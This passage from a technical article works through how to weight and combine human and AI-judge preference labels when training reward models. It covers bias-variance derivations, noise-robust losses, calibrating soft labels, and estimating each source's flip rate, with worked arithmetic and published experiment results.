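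(1 − a)² v/n_H + a² (v/n_A + b²).

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the best share for the AI labels:

a* = (v/n_H) / (v/n_H + v/n_A + b²).

With v = 1, n_A = 20,000 and b = 0.05, two sizes of human dataset give these results (own derivation and arithmetic):

| | 1,000 human labels | 10,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI share under pooling | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Best AI share | 0.28 | 0.04 |
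| Squared error, human labels only | 0.0010 | 0.00010 |
| Squared error, pooling | 0.0023 | 0.00114 |
| Squared error, best share | 0.0007 | 0.000096 |

With 1,000 human labels, pooling more than doubles the error of using the human labels alone, while the best share cuts that error by 28%. With 10,000, pooling makes the human-only error 11 times as large, and the best share cuts it by only 4%.

Converting the share into a weight for each comparison gives a simple formula:

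r = 1 + n_A b² / v.

The ratio is 51 in both columns. It depends on the number of AI labels but not on the number of human ones. With 1,000 AI labels it would be 3.5, and with 40,000 it would be 101. No fixed share or ratio suits every dataset size. The ratio for random flips stays at 2.8 however many labels there are.

Bias also limits how many human labels the AI labels can be worth. At the best weight, n_A AI labels are worth n_A / r human labels, which can't exceed v/b², or 400 in this example. The first 20,000 AI labels are worth 392 human labels, and another 980,000 would add the equivalent of fewer than eight more (own arithmetic).

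For preferences, v is at most 0.25 and b is the gap between the judge's probability of choosing A and people's. All the labels from a judge that is 5 percentage points off are together worth at most about 100 human labels on that kind of comparison, and those from a judge that is 30 points off are worth at most three. A reward model learns about many kinds of comparison at once, so n_A should be the number of AI labels for each kind. If the 155,000 comparisons in the mixture split evenly into 1,000 unrelated kinds, each would have 110 AI labels, and r would be 2.1 for a 5-point bias. With only ten kinds, r would be 111 (own arithmetic). Nobody knows how finely a neural network divides its data, so the formula shows which way to move the weight but not what value to give it.

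Large ratios are also hard to apply. For 1,000 human and 20,000 AI labels, the best weights are about 15 and 0.3. Multiplying each comparison's loss by its weight raises the average squared gradient by a factor of 11. Sampling human comparisons more often instead repeats each one about 15 times (own arithmetic).

A single weight for all AI labels also can't correct a bias within them, because it multiplies the loss on every label by the same number. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) treats AI labels as noisy versions of human ones and relates the two losses through a reweighting factor that depends on the prompt, both responses and the label. Suppose again that people choose the short answer 60% of the time and the AI judge chooses it 30% of the time. Matching the human rate requires a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2 on the judge's labels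 for the short answer and 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 on its labels for the long one (own arithmetic).

### The theory of learning from several sources

Learning theorists have studied this trade-off in a more general form. Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, train a classifier on a weighted sum of its errors on two datasets. One is a small target dataset from the setting that matters, and the other comes from somewhere else. Human labels correspond to the target and AI labels to the other dataset. Write h for the human share of the data and s for the human share of the loss. Leaving out constants, the bound on the extra error has the form

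C √(s²/h + (1 − s)²/(1 − h)) + (1 − s) M.

C measures the error from learning from a limited sample, and M measures the mismatch between the datasets. The sampling term is smallest when the datasets are pooled (s = h), and the mismatch term is smallest when only human labels are used (s = 1). The best s gives a bound at least as tight as either choice.

Unlike the bias formula, the bound gives AI labels no weight at all once there are enough human labels. In one of the paper's examples, this happens at about 3,130 target labels, however much other data there is. The bias formula never gives a share of exactly zero, because a small AI share a reduces the variance in proportion to a but adds squared bias in proportion to a². In the bound, the mismatch grows in proportion to a, so even a small share can add more to the bound than it removes. The practical difference is small, since the bias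 formula also gives AI labels very little influence when human labels are plentiful.

Ben-David and colleagues tested the idea on product reviews, with clothing as the target and other products as the extra data. The weights that minimised an approximation of the bound also gave low test error. To estimate the mismatch, they trained a classifier to tell the two sets of reviews apart, without using the reviews' labels. This method would fail for mixed preference data. In Driss and colleagues' mixture, the inputs hardly differ and the mismatch is in the labels given to the same input. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, calls this posterior drift and uses covariate shift for cases where the inputs differ. An estimate from the inputs alone would be close to zero and would favour pooling, so human labels are needed to measure the real mismatch.

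Another approach is to choose which sources to use. In *Learning from Data of Variable Quality*, Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2005) study sources that corrupt their data at different rates. They give efficient algorithms for choosing the best subset of the data when estimating the bias of a coin and when learning a classifier from noisy labels. In *Learning from Multiple Sources* (2008), they extend the theory to sources that differ from the target in other ways. They bound the expected loss from using every source within a given disparity of the target, then pick the subset that minimises the bound.

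Choosing a subset means using only weights of zero and one. In the random-flip example, the options are then equivalent to 45,000 or 46,200 error-free labels, while a weight of 2.8 gives the equivalent of 59,300. Subsets make more sense when a developer has many AI judges and some are nearly useless. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* also covers several sources and includes cases where unequal weights give a much lower target error than standard training.

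### Whether weights still work in large networks

All these calculations assume that the model has to compromise between labels. A large network can often fit every label in its training data, and then weights may stop mattering.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the class weights changed how many test images the networks called dogs. After enough passes over the data, most networks behaved as if they had been trained without the class weights. The same thing happened when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Flipping 5% of the training labels in the image task made little difference, because the networks could still fit the flipped labels.

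The reason is that the logistic loss flattens quickly once a label fits. Imagine two comparisons that share no parameters, one with a weight of 10 and the other with a weight of 1. Both start at D = 0, and training follows the gradient in very small steps. Both reward differences keep growing, but the ratio between them shrinks (own derivation; training time is the learning rate times the number of steps):

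| Training time | D at weight 1 | D at weight 10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 2.18 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 9.21 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 16.12 | 1.2 |

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain the case of a linear classifier that can separate its training data. Earlier work showed that when such a classifier is trained with the logistic loss, its boundary approaches the one farthest from the nearest examples. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies don't move that boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally analyze the fading effect in deep networks.

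The copying argument means that drawing human comparisons more often doesn't help here either. Removing examples does help, because it changes which ones are nearest. Byrd and Lipton found that dropping part of one class shifted the network's predictions, but weighting the loss to compensate did not. Penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of the weights' influence, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. A developer who relies on the penalty would have to tune it together with the weight.

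Wang and colleagues instead change the loss so that it flattens more slowly. Their loss is 1 / (D − (β − 1))^α above a threshold β, so it falls as a power of D rather than exponentially. With α = 1, a weight of 10 in the two-comparison example keeps D about 2.2 times as large (the cube root of 10), however long training lasts (own derivation). Their theory of unbalanced classes similarly finds that if one class is τ times as common as the other, the rare class needs a weight of about τ³, not τ. On two image datasets, the new loss with weights improved test accuracy by up to 9% over the weighted standard loss.

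When a reward model is trained with the standard loss, σ(D) estimates the probability that people prefer one response. A drawback of switching to the slower loss is that σ(D) can no longer be interpreted this way. Wang and colleagues also found that stopping training early makes weights useful under either loss.

Most reward models stop early in this sense. Driss and colleagues make one pass over the data, about 1,200 steps for the full mixture (own arithmetic), so the model trains on each label before it could have memorised it. Their results are direct evidence that weights work in this setting. They learned a separate weight for each comparison with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, then used the same weights to train models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for a single pass. The learned weights beat equal weighting at every size. A fixed source weight is cruder but acts on the loss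 in the same way.

The weights probably still have an effect after a few passes. Byrd and Lipton note that developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, while the most extreme weights took more than 100 to stop affecting its predictions. The risk is higher when a small human dataset is repeated many times, as in the example with 15 repeats, because the model may fit all the human labels while it is still seeing AI labels for the first time. But when labels on the same pair contradict each other, no model can fit both, so the weights continue to determine the compromise however long training lasts.

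### Published recipes

No published experiment seems to vary a fixed human-to-AI weight and report the results. Driss and colleagues compare equal weights with individually learned ones but do not test any other fixed ratio. Banerjee and colleagues vary how the budget is split, which changes the examples as well as each source's share.

Developers who have described combining human and AI labels usually use each source for different topics. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites an early assistant whose reward model learned harmlessness from AI labels and helpfulness from human ones, but doesn't mention any weighting by source. Giving the human labels more weight in a dataset like that would also make helpfulness count for more relative to harmlessness, so a developer couldn't choose the weight on label quality alone.

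The closest published tests adjust the mix of topics instead of the mix of label sources. *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents open language models, started with 100,000 examples drawn almost uniformly from its prompts. To test the effect of giving a topic extra weight, it combined 50,000 of those examples with 50,000 from that topic alone. The near-uniform mix was already a strong baseline. More data didn't always improve DPO, so *Olmo 3* also tuned the dataset size. That finding is a reason not to add AI labels without limit.

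A small test of source weights could try human-to-AI weight ratios of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, plus a run on human labels alone. This would cover both the modest weights that suit random flips and the larger ones that suit systematic errors. Repeating the test with twice as many AI labels would help show which kind of error is present, because the best ratio should stay the same if the errors are random flips and rise if they are systematic.

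## Loss functions that allow for a different error rate in each source

Source weights leave the score gaps too small because the loss still treats every label as correct. A developer can instead include each source's flip rate e_k in the loss, so that labels from less reliable sources count as weaker evidence. Suppose that people flip 5% of their labels and the AI judge flips 25%, both at random. Estimating these rates is a separate problem.

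### Three losses for labels that may be wrong

The Bradley-Terry loss is l(D) = −log σ(D), and exp denotes the exponential function because e now stands for a flip rate. Reversing a comparison's label changes its loss from l(D) to l(−D).

The smoothed loss treats each label as correct with probability 1 − e and reversed with probability e, and averages the two losses:

smoothed loss = (1 − e) l(D) + e l(−D).

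Mitchell proposed conservative DPO in 2023. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used the same loss formula to train reward models in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*.

The noisy-label likelihood averages probabilities instead of losses. If an error-free source would give the label with probability σ(D), a source with flip rate e gives it with probability (1 − e)σ(D) + eσ(−D). The loss is minus the log of that probability:

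noisy-label loss = −log[(1 − e)σ(D) + eσ(−D)].

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) traces this approach to Copas's 1988 work on logistic regression with misclassified outcomes. It also connects the approach to Crowd-BT, a 2013 method for ranking items from crowd workers' comparisons, which gives each annotator a separate reliability. Treating people as one annotator and the AI judge as another adapts this method to a mixed dataset.

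The unbiased noise correction subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) l(D) − e l(−D)] / (1 − 2e).

Natarajan and colleagues developed this correction in 2013 for classifiers trained on noisy labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) applied it to DPO in *Provably Robust DPO*, calling the result robust DPO, and also gave a version for reward models.

To see why it works, suppose that the correct label has reward difference D. With probability 1 − e the source reports that label, and with probability e it reports the opposite, which swaps l(D) and l(−D) in the formula. In the average over these two cases the l(−D) terms cancel, which leaves

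[(1 − e)² − e²] l(D) / (1 − 2e) = l(D).

The average loss on noisy labels is therefore the ordinary loss on clean ones.

A short identity makes the losses easier to compare. Since σ(−D) = exp(−D) σ(D), taking minus the log of both sides gives l(−D) = l(D) + D. Substituting this into the formulas gives

smoothed loss = l(D) + eD,

corrected loss = l(D) − eD / (1 − 2e).

For an AI label with an error rate of e = 0.25, smoothing adds 0.25D to the loss, where D is the reward difference, which penalises large differences, while the correction subtracts 0.5D, which encourages them (own derivation).

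The two adjustments have opposite signs, so it matters which one a paper or a piece of code uses, but the names are unreliable. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) credits Chowdhury and colleagues with robust DPO but prints the smoothed loss under that name. The losses can be told apart by the size of the gradient at D = 0, which is ½ for the standard loss, less than ½ for the smoothed loss and more than ½ for the correction.

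### What each loss recovers from flipped labels

If error-free labels would favour response A over response B with probability P for a given kind of comparison, a source with flip rate e favours A with probability q = e + (1 − 2e)P, as shown for pooling. With plenty of labels and a flexible model, training settles where the expected gradient with respect to d, the model's score for A minus its score for B, is zero (own derivation).

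For the smoothed loss, the expected gradient is σ(d) − q + e(2q − 1), so the model learns

σ(d) = e + (1 − 2e)q.

Smoothing applies the flip formula to labels that already contain the flips, so it shrinks the preference by the factor 1 − 2e a second time.

The noisy-label loss is lowest when the model's prediction for the reported labels matches what the source reports, that is, when e + (1 − 2e)σ(d) = q. Solving for σ(d) gives P, the clean preference. The corrected loss has expected gradient σ(d) − q − e(2q − 1)/(1 − 2e), which is also zero at σ(d) = P.

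Here are the score gaps that the model would learn when P = 0.9, for which the true gap is 2.20. The mixture has 45,000 human and 110,000 AI labels, and each source keeps its own flip rate (own arithmetic):

| Loss | Human labels only | AI labels only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.82 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| Smoothed | 1.54 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Noisy-label | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Corrected | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

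Smoothing doesn't change which response ranks first, because (1 − 2e)² is positive. It also limits the damage from memorised mistakes when most comparisons have only one label. Under the standard loss, a model that memorises a label can keep increasing D, while the smoothed loss on a single label is lowest at D = log((1 − e)/e), which is 2.94 for a human label and 1.10 for an AI label (own derivation).

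Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Human Preferences Flip* that the noisy-label loss and the clean loss are lowest at the same point when the flip rates are right. Chowdhury and colleagues object to the noisy-label loss, as well as to smoothing, because its average value differs from that of the clean loss. The values do differ, but training depends on where a loss is lowest, not on its value there.

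That equivalence can fail if no single set of scores fits the true preferences. The correction still works in that case because its average equals the clean loss at every value of D, so both have their minimum in the same place whatever the model can represent (own derivation).

### Why one average flip rate isn't enough

If every topic had the same mix of human and AI labels, correcting with one average flip rate would recover the same gap as correcting with a separate rate for each source. The mixture above has an average flip rate of 19.2%, and correcting for that rate also gives P. In real datasets the mix varies by topic, so the average rate is wrong for almost all of them.

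Write ê for the rate that the developer assumes. The noisy-label loss and the correction both lead to

σ(d) = (q − ê) / (1 − 2ê).

Suppose one topic has only AI labels, another has only human labels, and P is 0.9 in both. With ê = 0.192, the formula gives 0.82 for the AI-labelled topic, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.55 instead of 2.20. For the human-labelled topic it gives 1.08, which is too high to be a probability. No finite score gap fits that value, so the scores keep moving apart for as long as training lasts (own arithmetic). Using a separate error rate for each source avoids both errors.

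The same formula shows the effect of misjudging one source's error rate. If the AI judge's true rate is 25%, assuming 20% gives a gap of 1.61 and assuming 15% gives 1.30. Assuming 30% gives a probability of exactly 1, which means an infinite gap. A developer who is unsure of a rate should guess low, because an underestimate still improves on the standard loss, which gives a gap of 0.85, while an overestimate can make the scores diverge.

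### How hard each label pushes the model

The losses also differ in how they respond to a single label. These are their gradients with respect to D (own arithmetic):

| Loss | Source | D = −4 | D = 0 | D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | either | −0.982 | −0.500 | −0.018 |
| Smoothed | human | −0.932 | −0.450 | +0.032 |
| Smoothed | AI | −0.732 | −0.250 | +0.232 |
| Noisy-label | human | −0.240 | −0.450 | −0.017 |
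| Noisy-label | AI | −0.034 | −0.250 | −0.012 |
| Corrected | human | −1.038 | −0.556 | −0.074 |
| Corrected | AI | −1.482 | −1.000 | −0.518 |

A negative gradient raises the score of the response that the label prefers. At D = 4, the smoothed loss has positive gradients because the gap has already passed the loss's minimum, so a label for A lowers A's score relative to B's.

The noisy-label loss responds least to labels that strongly contradict the model. At D = −4, the model gives the labelled response a 1.8% chance of being the better one. By Bayes' rule, an AI label for that response raises the chance to 5.2%, and a human label raises it to 25.8%. The size of the gradient equals this increase, which is 0.034 for the AI label and 0.240 for the human label (own derivation). The human label's gradient is therefore seven times as large, although neither source has an explicit weight.

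This protects the model from flipped labels on easy comparisons, but it also makes the model's confident mistakes hard to correct. The gradient is largest at about D = −0.5 for an AI label and about D = −1.5 for a human label, and it shrinks as D falls further. If a first stage of training on biased labels left the model with a strong preference for long answers, correct labels favouring short answers would then have little effect under this loss. Under the standard loss, the gradient from those labels would be close to its maximum.

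The correction enlarges the gradient from every label, especially for labels from the less reliable source. Chowdhury and colleagues note that this makes updates larger in the right direction when a label is correct and in the wrong direction when it isn't. Correct labels are more common, so the average update is in the right direction.

In the egg example, D was −2 for the AI label and 2 for the human label, so under the standard loss the AI label's gradient was 7.4 times as large as the human label's. The ratio is 9.1 with smoothing, 7.9 with the correction and 1.5 with the noisy-label loss (own arithmetic).

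### The source weights hidden in these losses

At D = 0, the gradient of both the smoothed and noisy-label losses with respect to D has magnitude (1 − 2e)/2, where e is the source's error rate. With error rates of 5% for human labels and 25% for AI labels, a human label therefore has 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 times the influence of an AI label. This is the best ratio of source weights for random flips and near-ties, so neither loss needs an extra source weight in that case.

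The corrected loss has a gradient of magnitude 1/(2(1 − 2e)) at D = 0, which gives the AI label 1.8 times the influence of the human one. This makes the result noisier but doesn't bias it. For telling which response is preferred in a near-tie, the 45,000 human labels alone are equivalent to about 36,500 error-free labels. Adding the 110,000 AI labels raises this to 64,000 under the noisy-label loss but only to 48,500 under the correction (own derivation).

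Chowdhury and colleagues point out that leaving out the division by 1 − 2e doesn't change which model minimises the loss, which is true when all labels have the same flip rate. With two sources whose flip rates differ, leaving it out changes their relative weights and raises the equivalent number of labels from 48,500 to 58,800. Multiplying each source's corrected loss by (1 − 2e_k)² restores the full 64,000 (own derivation). A developer who uses the correction on mixed data should include this factor.

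Training on noisier labels requires more of them, whichever loss is used. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of models, the number of labels needed with their correction grows with the error rate e as 1/(1 − 2e)², the same rate as for a majority vote.

### The correction has no lower limit

As D grows, l(D) approaches zero but the term −eD/(1 − 2e) keeps falling. The corrected loss on one AI label is about −2 at D = 4, −5 at D = 10 and −50 at D = 100. A model that can fit each comparison separately can lower the loss without limit by widening the score gaps, and it will do this for flipped labels too. The standard loss also keeps falling as the gaps on memorised labels grow, but its gradient with respect to D soon becomes tiny, while the corrected loss's gradient on an AI label never falls below 0.5 in size.

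Contradictory labels keep the gap finite when there are enough labels on similar comparisons, but a small sample may by chance contain too few contradictory ones. When P = 0.9, the AI judge favours A 70% of the time, and the correction has no finite best gap if 75% or more of the labels in a sample favour A. This happens 38% of the time with 10 labels, 16% with 100 and about 0.03% with 1,000 (own arithmetic). The noisy-label loss has no finite best gap in these samples either, but it does less harm because its gradient shrinks as the gap grows.

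The corrected loss is also noisy when D is large. Its standard deviation is |D| √(e(1 − e)) / (1 − 2e), which follows from the variance that Chowdhury and colleagues derive and the identity above. For an AI label at D = 4, the corrected loss has a standard deviation of 3.5, while the clean loss it estimates is only 0.02 (own arithmetic).

Chowdhury and colleagues' proof avoids the problem by assuming that the model's parameters and outputs stay within fixed bounds. Their experiments use short training runs of 1,000 steps with 16 comparisons each, which in one experiment amounts to 1.6 passes over the data (own arithmetic). They also recommend tuning e by cross-validation, which lets a developer choose a smaller value if the full correction makes training unstable.

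A developer can also stop rewarding increases in D beyond some limit, or penalise large scores. Both methods keep the loss from falling indefinitely, but they again shrink the largest gaps somewhat.

### Soft labels from the AI judge

A single flip rate treats all of a judge's verdicts as equally reliable, even though some comparisons are much closer than others. A language model can provide more detail, because it assigns a score to every token (word or piece of a word) that it might write next. If the judge's scores for the answers "A" and "B" are z_A and z_B, its probability for A is

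p = σ(z_A − z_B).

This probability is a soft label. It replaces the verdict in the loss:

soft-label loss = p l(d) + (1 − p) l(−d) = l(d) + (1 − p)d.

The formula looks like smoothing with a separate flip rate of 1 − p for each comparison, but the soft label replaces the verdict, so the loss is lowest at σ(d) = p. Smoothing shrinks the preference twice because it adds uncertainty to a verdict that may already be flipped. Lee and colleagues used soft labels in their summarisation experiments, whereas the Gemini labels in Driss and colleagues' mixtures are plain verdicts.

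The reward model learns whatever p the judge supplies, so the judge needs to be calibrated to human preferences. This means that people choose A on 70% of the comparisons where p = 0.7, and likewise for other values. If a judge is overconfident and people choose A on only 70% of the comparisons where p = 0.9, its soft labels would teach the model a reward gap of 2.20 between the two responses, when the correct gap is 0.85.

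The usual fix is to divide the judge's score difference by a constant T, called a temperature, before applying σ. In this example T would be about 2.6 (2.20/0.85, own arithmetic). A developer chooses the T that makes the adjusted probabilities best fit a set of human-labelled comparisons. Those labels contain errors too. If people really agree with the judge 70% of the time but flip 5% of their labels, the measured agreement is 68%. Fitting T with the noisy-label loss, using the human flip rate, accounts for these errors.

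A temperature makes a judge less confident but never changes which response it prefers. If people prefer the short answer 60% of the time and the judge gives it a probability of 0.3, no temperature raises that probability above 0.5. Calibration over a whole dataset can also hide opposite errors. A judge might give response A a probability of 0.7 on two equally common topics, while people choose A 90% of the time on one and 50% on the other. The judge would look calibrated overall but be wrong on both topics. Checking each topic separately would reveal these errors but require more human labels.

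When the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, the verdict's token probability reflects how well the verdict follows from that reasoning, and is often near 0 or 1 even when the two responses are similarly good. Sampling several pieces of reasoning and averaging the verdicts gives a better estimate of the judge's uncertainty. This also works when a provider doesn't release token scores. If the judge tends to favour the response it sees first, averaging over both orders removes much of that effect.

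A developer can use calibrated soft labels for the AI comparisons and the noisy-label loss for the human ones in the same training run. Where the judge is calibrated, both losses are lowest at σ(d) = P, so they train the model towards the same gap d (own derivation).

### Tests with known flip rates

To test smoothing and the correction, researchers have flipped labels on purpose and compared the results. The tests described here flip labels within one dataset and use a single value of e for all of it, rather than one for each source. They show how the formulas behave on artificial noise, but the case for separate human and AI error rates still depends on the derivations.

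Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, for one pass over about 27,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, each labeled for which response is safer. They flipped 0% to 30% of the labels at random. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to judge how often the model's response was safer than the one labeled safer in the dataset.

Luo and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters for two passes over 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, with three random seeds, and set e to the true flip rate. A Skywork reward model compared its answers on 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by standard DPO on unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% therefore means as good as training without added flips. The table gives win rates in per cent:

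| Test | Loss | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | Standard | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 |
| | Smoothed | 45.3 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 42.7 |
| | Corrected | 46.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 43.0 |
| Luo and colleagues | Standard | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| | Smoothed | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| | Corrected | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |

In Luo and colleagues' test, the correction recovered 85% of the performance lost to flipped labels at a 10% flip rate, 59% at 20% and 35% at 30% (own arithmetic). The corrected loss is right on average at every flip rate, so the growing shortfall probably comes from limited data. In theory, training with 30% of labels flipped takes about six times as many labels as training with none flipped. Smoothing did worse than the standard loss at every flip rate, as expected from its double shrinkage.

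The win-rate differences in the *CompassDPO* test are too small to support strong conclusions. With about 3,000 test comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of 0.9 points, and most of the gaps between losses are 1 or 2 points (own arithmetic). The losses differ more clearly at 30% flips on a second measure, the share of responses to 798 prompts that a safety classifier judged unsafe. This share was 65.7% for the correction, 69.1% for the standard loss and 71.3% for smoothing.

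The correction's lead in win rate was largest when no flips had been added to the labels. With Llama-3-8B, the win rates in that setting were 82.1% for the correction, 69.2% for the standard loss and 59.5% for smoothing. The original labels may contain errors that the correction fixes. But the losses with larger gradients also had higher win rates, and all three used the same learning rate for a single pass, so the correction may just have trained the model further. Liu, Yang and colleagues say they took each baseline's settings from its original paper, but they don't report the value of e. Tuning the learning rate separately for each loss could distinguish between the two explanations.

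The best result for the correction comes from Chowdhury and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier to label 10,000 comparisons correctly, then flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, they measured the average reward with the same classifier. The correction scored 0.99, standard DPO 0.88 and smoothing 0.83. Training on clean labels also scored 0.99.

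The formulas may explain why smoothing did badly. The classifier always prefers the same response, so P is 1, and flipping 40% of the labels lowers it to 0.6. A model trained with the standard loss would then learn a gap of 0.41, and one trained with smoothing would learn a gap of only 0.08 (own arithmetic). DPO measures gaps relative to the starting model, so a gap that small means the model has barely changed.

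Chowdhury and colleagues also trained separate reward models on these labels and then used reinforcement learning. The correction scored 0.94, smoothing 0.87 and the standard loss 0.78. Smoothing beat the standard loss here, perhaps because a reward model with small gaps can still rank reviews correctly. This test is the closest to ordinary reward modelling, but it covers only one task and one flip rate, and its standard of correctness is unusually clear.

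On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, where the true flip rate is unknown, they tried values of e from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 worked best for the correction. With Llama-2-7B, the improvement in win rate over the starting model was 51% for the correction, 46% for standard DPO and 39% for smoothing. The comparison with smoothing somewhat favours the correction, because smoothing used the value of e that had been tuned for the correction.

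None of these experiments with language models includes the noisy-label loss with a single flip rate, but Luo and colleagues tested it in simulations where a linear model generated the preferences and the true parameters were known. With 10% to 40% of labels flipped at random, the average relative error in the parameters was 0.63 for the standard loss, 0.41 for the correction and 0.39 for the noisy-label loss.

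Most of that improvement came from restoring the size of the parameters. The angle between the learned and true parameters, which determines how the model ranks responses, was 0.383 for both the standard loss and the correction and 0.374 for the noisy-label loss. So on random flips, the correction widened the gaps between response scores but didn't improve the ranking. If a developer only uses the reward model to pick the best of several responses, the correction may not help much.

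The noisy-label loss had a clearer advantage when Luo and colleagues flipped only comparisons with an obvious winner. Its angle error was 0.093, compared with 0.147 for the correction and 0.150 for the standard loss. This fits the gradients above, because a flipped label on an easy comparison strongly contradicts the model's prediction, and the noisy-label loss largely ignores such labels. With no added flips, though, the standard loss had the lowest error, at 0.16, compared with 0.31 for the noisy-label loss and 0.45 for the correction.

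Losses with a single error rate have more trouble with flips that depend on the content of the responses. Xu and colleagues made the chance of a flip depend on features of the two responses, such as their length, then trained Pythia-1B with DPO on UltraFeedback. With 20% of labels flipped, the model trained with the correction predicted 61.7% of clean labels correctly, compared with 59.0% for smoothing. But its responses beat the starting model's 55% of the time, compared with 66% for smoothing. With 40% flipped, the correction's accuracy was 47.7%, worse than guessing and below the standard loss's 51.9%.

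The correction isn't guaranteed to be unbiased for such errors. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) states that it is unbiased when flips are independent of one another and equally likely in both directions. An AI judge that favours long answers violates the second condition, because it mislabels comparisons far more often when the short answer is better than when the long one is.

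## Estimating each source's errors, including errors that are not random flips

The corrected losses need a flip rate for each source, and developers often have only the agreement rate between people and the AI judge to estimate it from. Suppose that every comparison has one correct label. People report its opposite with probability e_H and the AI judge does so with probability e_A, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

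A = (1 − e_H)(1 − e_A) + e_H e_A.

Doubling this and subtracting one gives

2A − 1 = (1 − 2e_H)(1 − 2e_A).

One equation can't determine two unknowns. Gemini agreed with Arena's voters about 68% of the time, so 2A − 1 is 0.36, and all of these pairs of flip rates fit (own derivation):

| Human flip rate | AI flip rate | Best ratio of human to AI weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 2.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.275 | 1.8 |
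| 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 0.32 | 0 | 0.36 |

The last column uses the rule that weights are proportional to 1 − 2e. The same agreement rate is consistent with both nearly tripling the weight of human labels and giving AI labels more weight than human ones.

Differences of opinion among people add another unknown. Suppose people would choose response A with probability P, and each source draws its error-free label from that split. The right-hand side of the equation is then multiplied by the average of (2P − 1)² over all comparisons. If opinion on every comparison splits 80 to 20, this average is 0.36, and two error-free sources would agree only 68% of the time (own derivation). The Arena figure could therefore, in principle, arise without any labeling errors.

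Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, face a similar problem with chatbot users who vote for the better of two responses. They give each user an attentiveness between 0 and 1, equal to 1 − 2e, where e is the user's flip rate. A user who picks model A's response 60% of the time could be fully attentive and truly prefer it 60% of the time. The user could also have an attentiveness of 0.2, or a flip rate of 40%, and truly prefer model A's response every time. More votes from this user can't distinguish the two cases, so Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate how often model A gives the better response.

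### Adding a third source or a second human label

A third source C makes the flip rates solvable if its errors are independent of the other two. Write c for 2A − 1, with subscripts for the two sources. Each c is a product of two factors, so multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves one source's factor:

(1 − 2e_H)² = c_HA c_HC / c_AC.

For example, suppose people and the AI judge agree 68% of the time, people and an expert panel 86%, and the judge and the panel 70.25%. The formula and its counterparts give flip rates of 10% for people, 27.5% for the judge and 5% for the panel (own derivation). This method doesn't require knowing which labels are right, as long as every source is right more often than wrong.

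A second AI judge would be the cheapest third source, but AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges agree 90% of the time, roughly as often as the language models in *TaP*, and each agrees with people 68% of the time. The formula then gives a flip rate of 30% for people and 5% for each judge, so AI labels would get 2.2 times the weight of human ones. If the true rates are 10% for people and 27.5% for each judge, human labels should get more weight, but the formula gives them less because it treats the judges' shared bias as evidence of accuracy (own arithmetic).

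Having two people label the same comparison is usually safer. If their errors are independent and each comparison has one correct label, then c_HH = (1 − 2e_H)². An agreement rate of 82% between people gives e_H = 0.10, and the 68% agreement with the judge then gives e_A = 0.275. With 500 comparisons labelled twice, the estimate of e_H has a standard error of about one percentage point (own arithmetic). But people share some biases. If two annotators both prefer flattering responses, they will agree on the wrong label, and the estimate of e_H will be too low.

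Repeated human labels have another advantage when opinion is divided. The factor for divided opinion appears in both c_HH and c_HA, so it cancels from their ratio:

c_HH / c_HA = (1 − 2e_H) / (1 − 2e_A).

This is the best ratio of human to AI weight for near-ties, and in the example it is 1.8 whether people disagree because of mistakes or taste (own derivation, assuming that the judge's error-free labels follow the same split of opinion as people's). In *TaP*, people agreed with each other about as often as with language models, around 80% of the time, which would make the ratio about 1. The noise-corrected losses require the flip rates themselves, so a developer who uses them still has to separate mistakes from taste.

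The design in *Users as Annotators* also suggests how to estimate this ratio when no comparison has both labels, as in Driss and colleagues' mixtures. Cai and Li propose generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other, because careless users will favour the stronger model less. If error-free labels would favour the stronger model with probability μ, labels from source k favour it with probability

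½ + (1 − 2e_k)(μ − ½).

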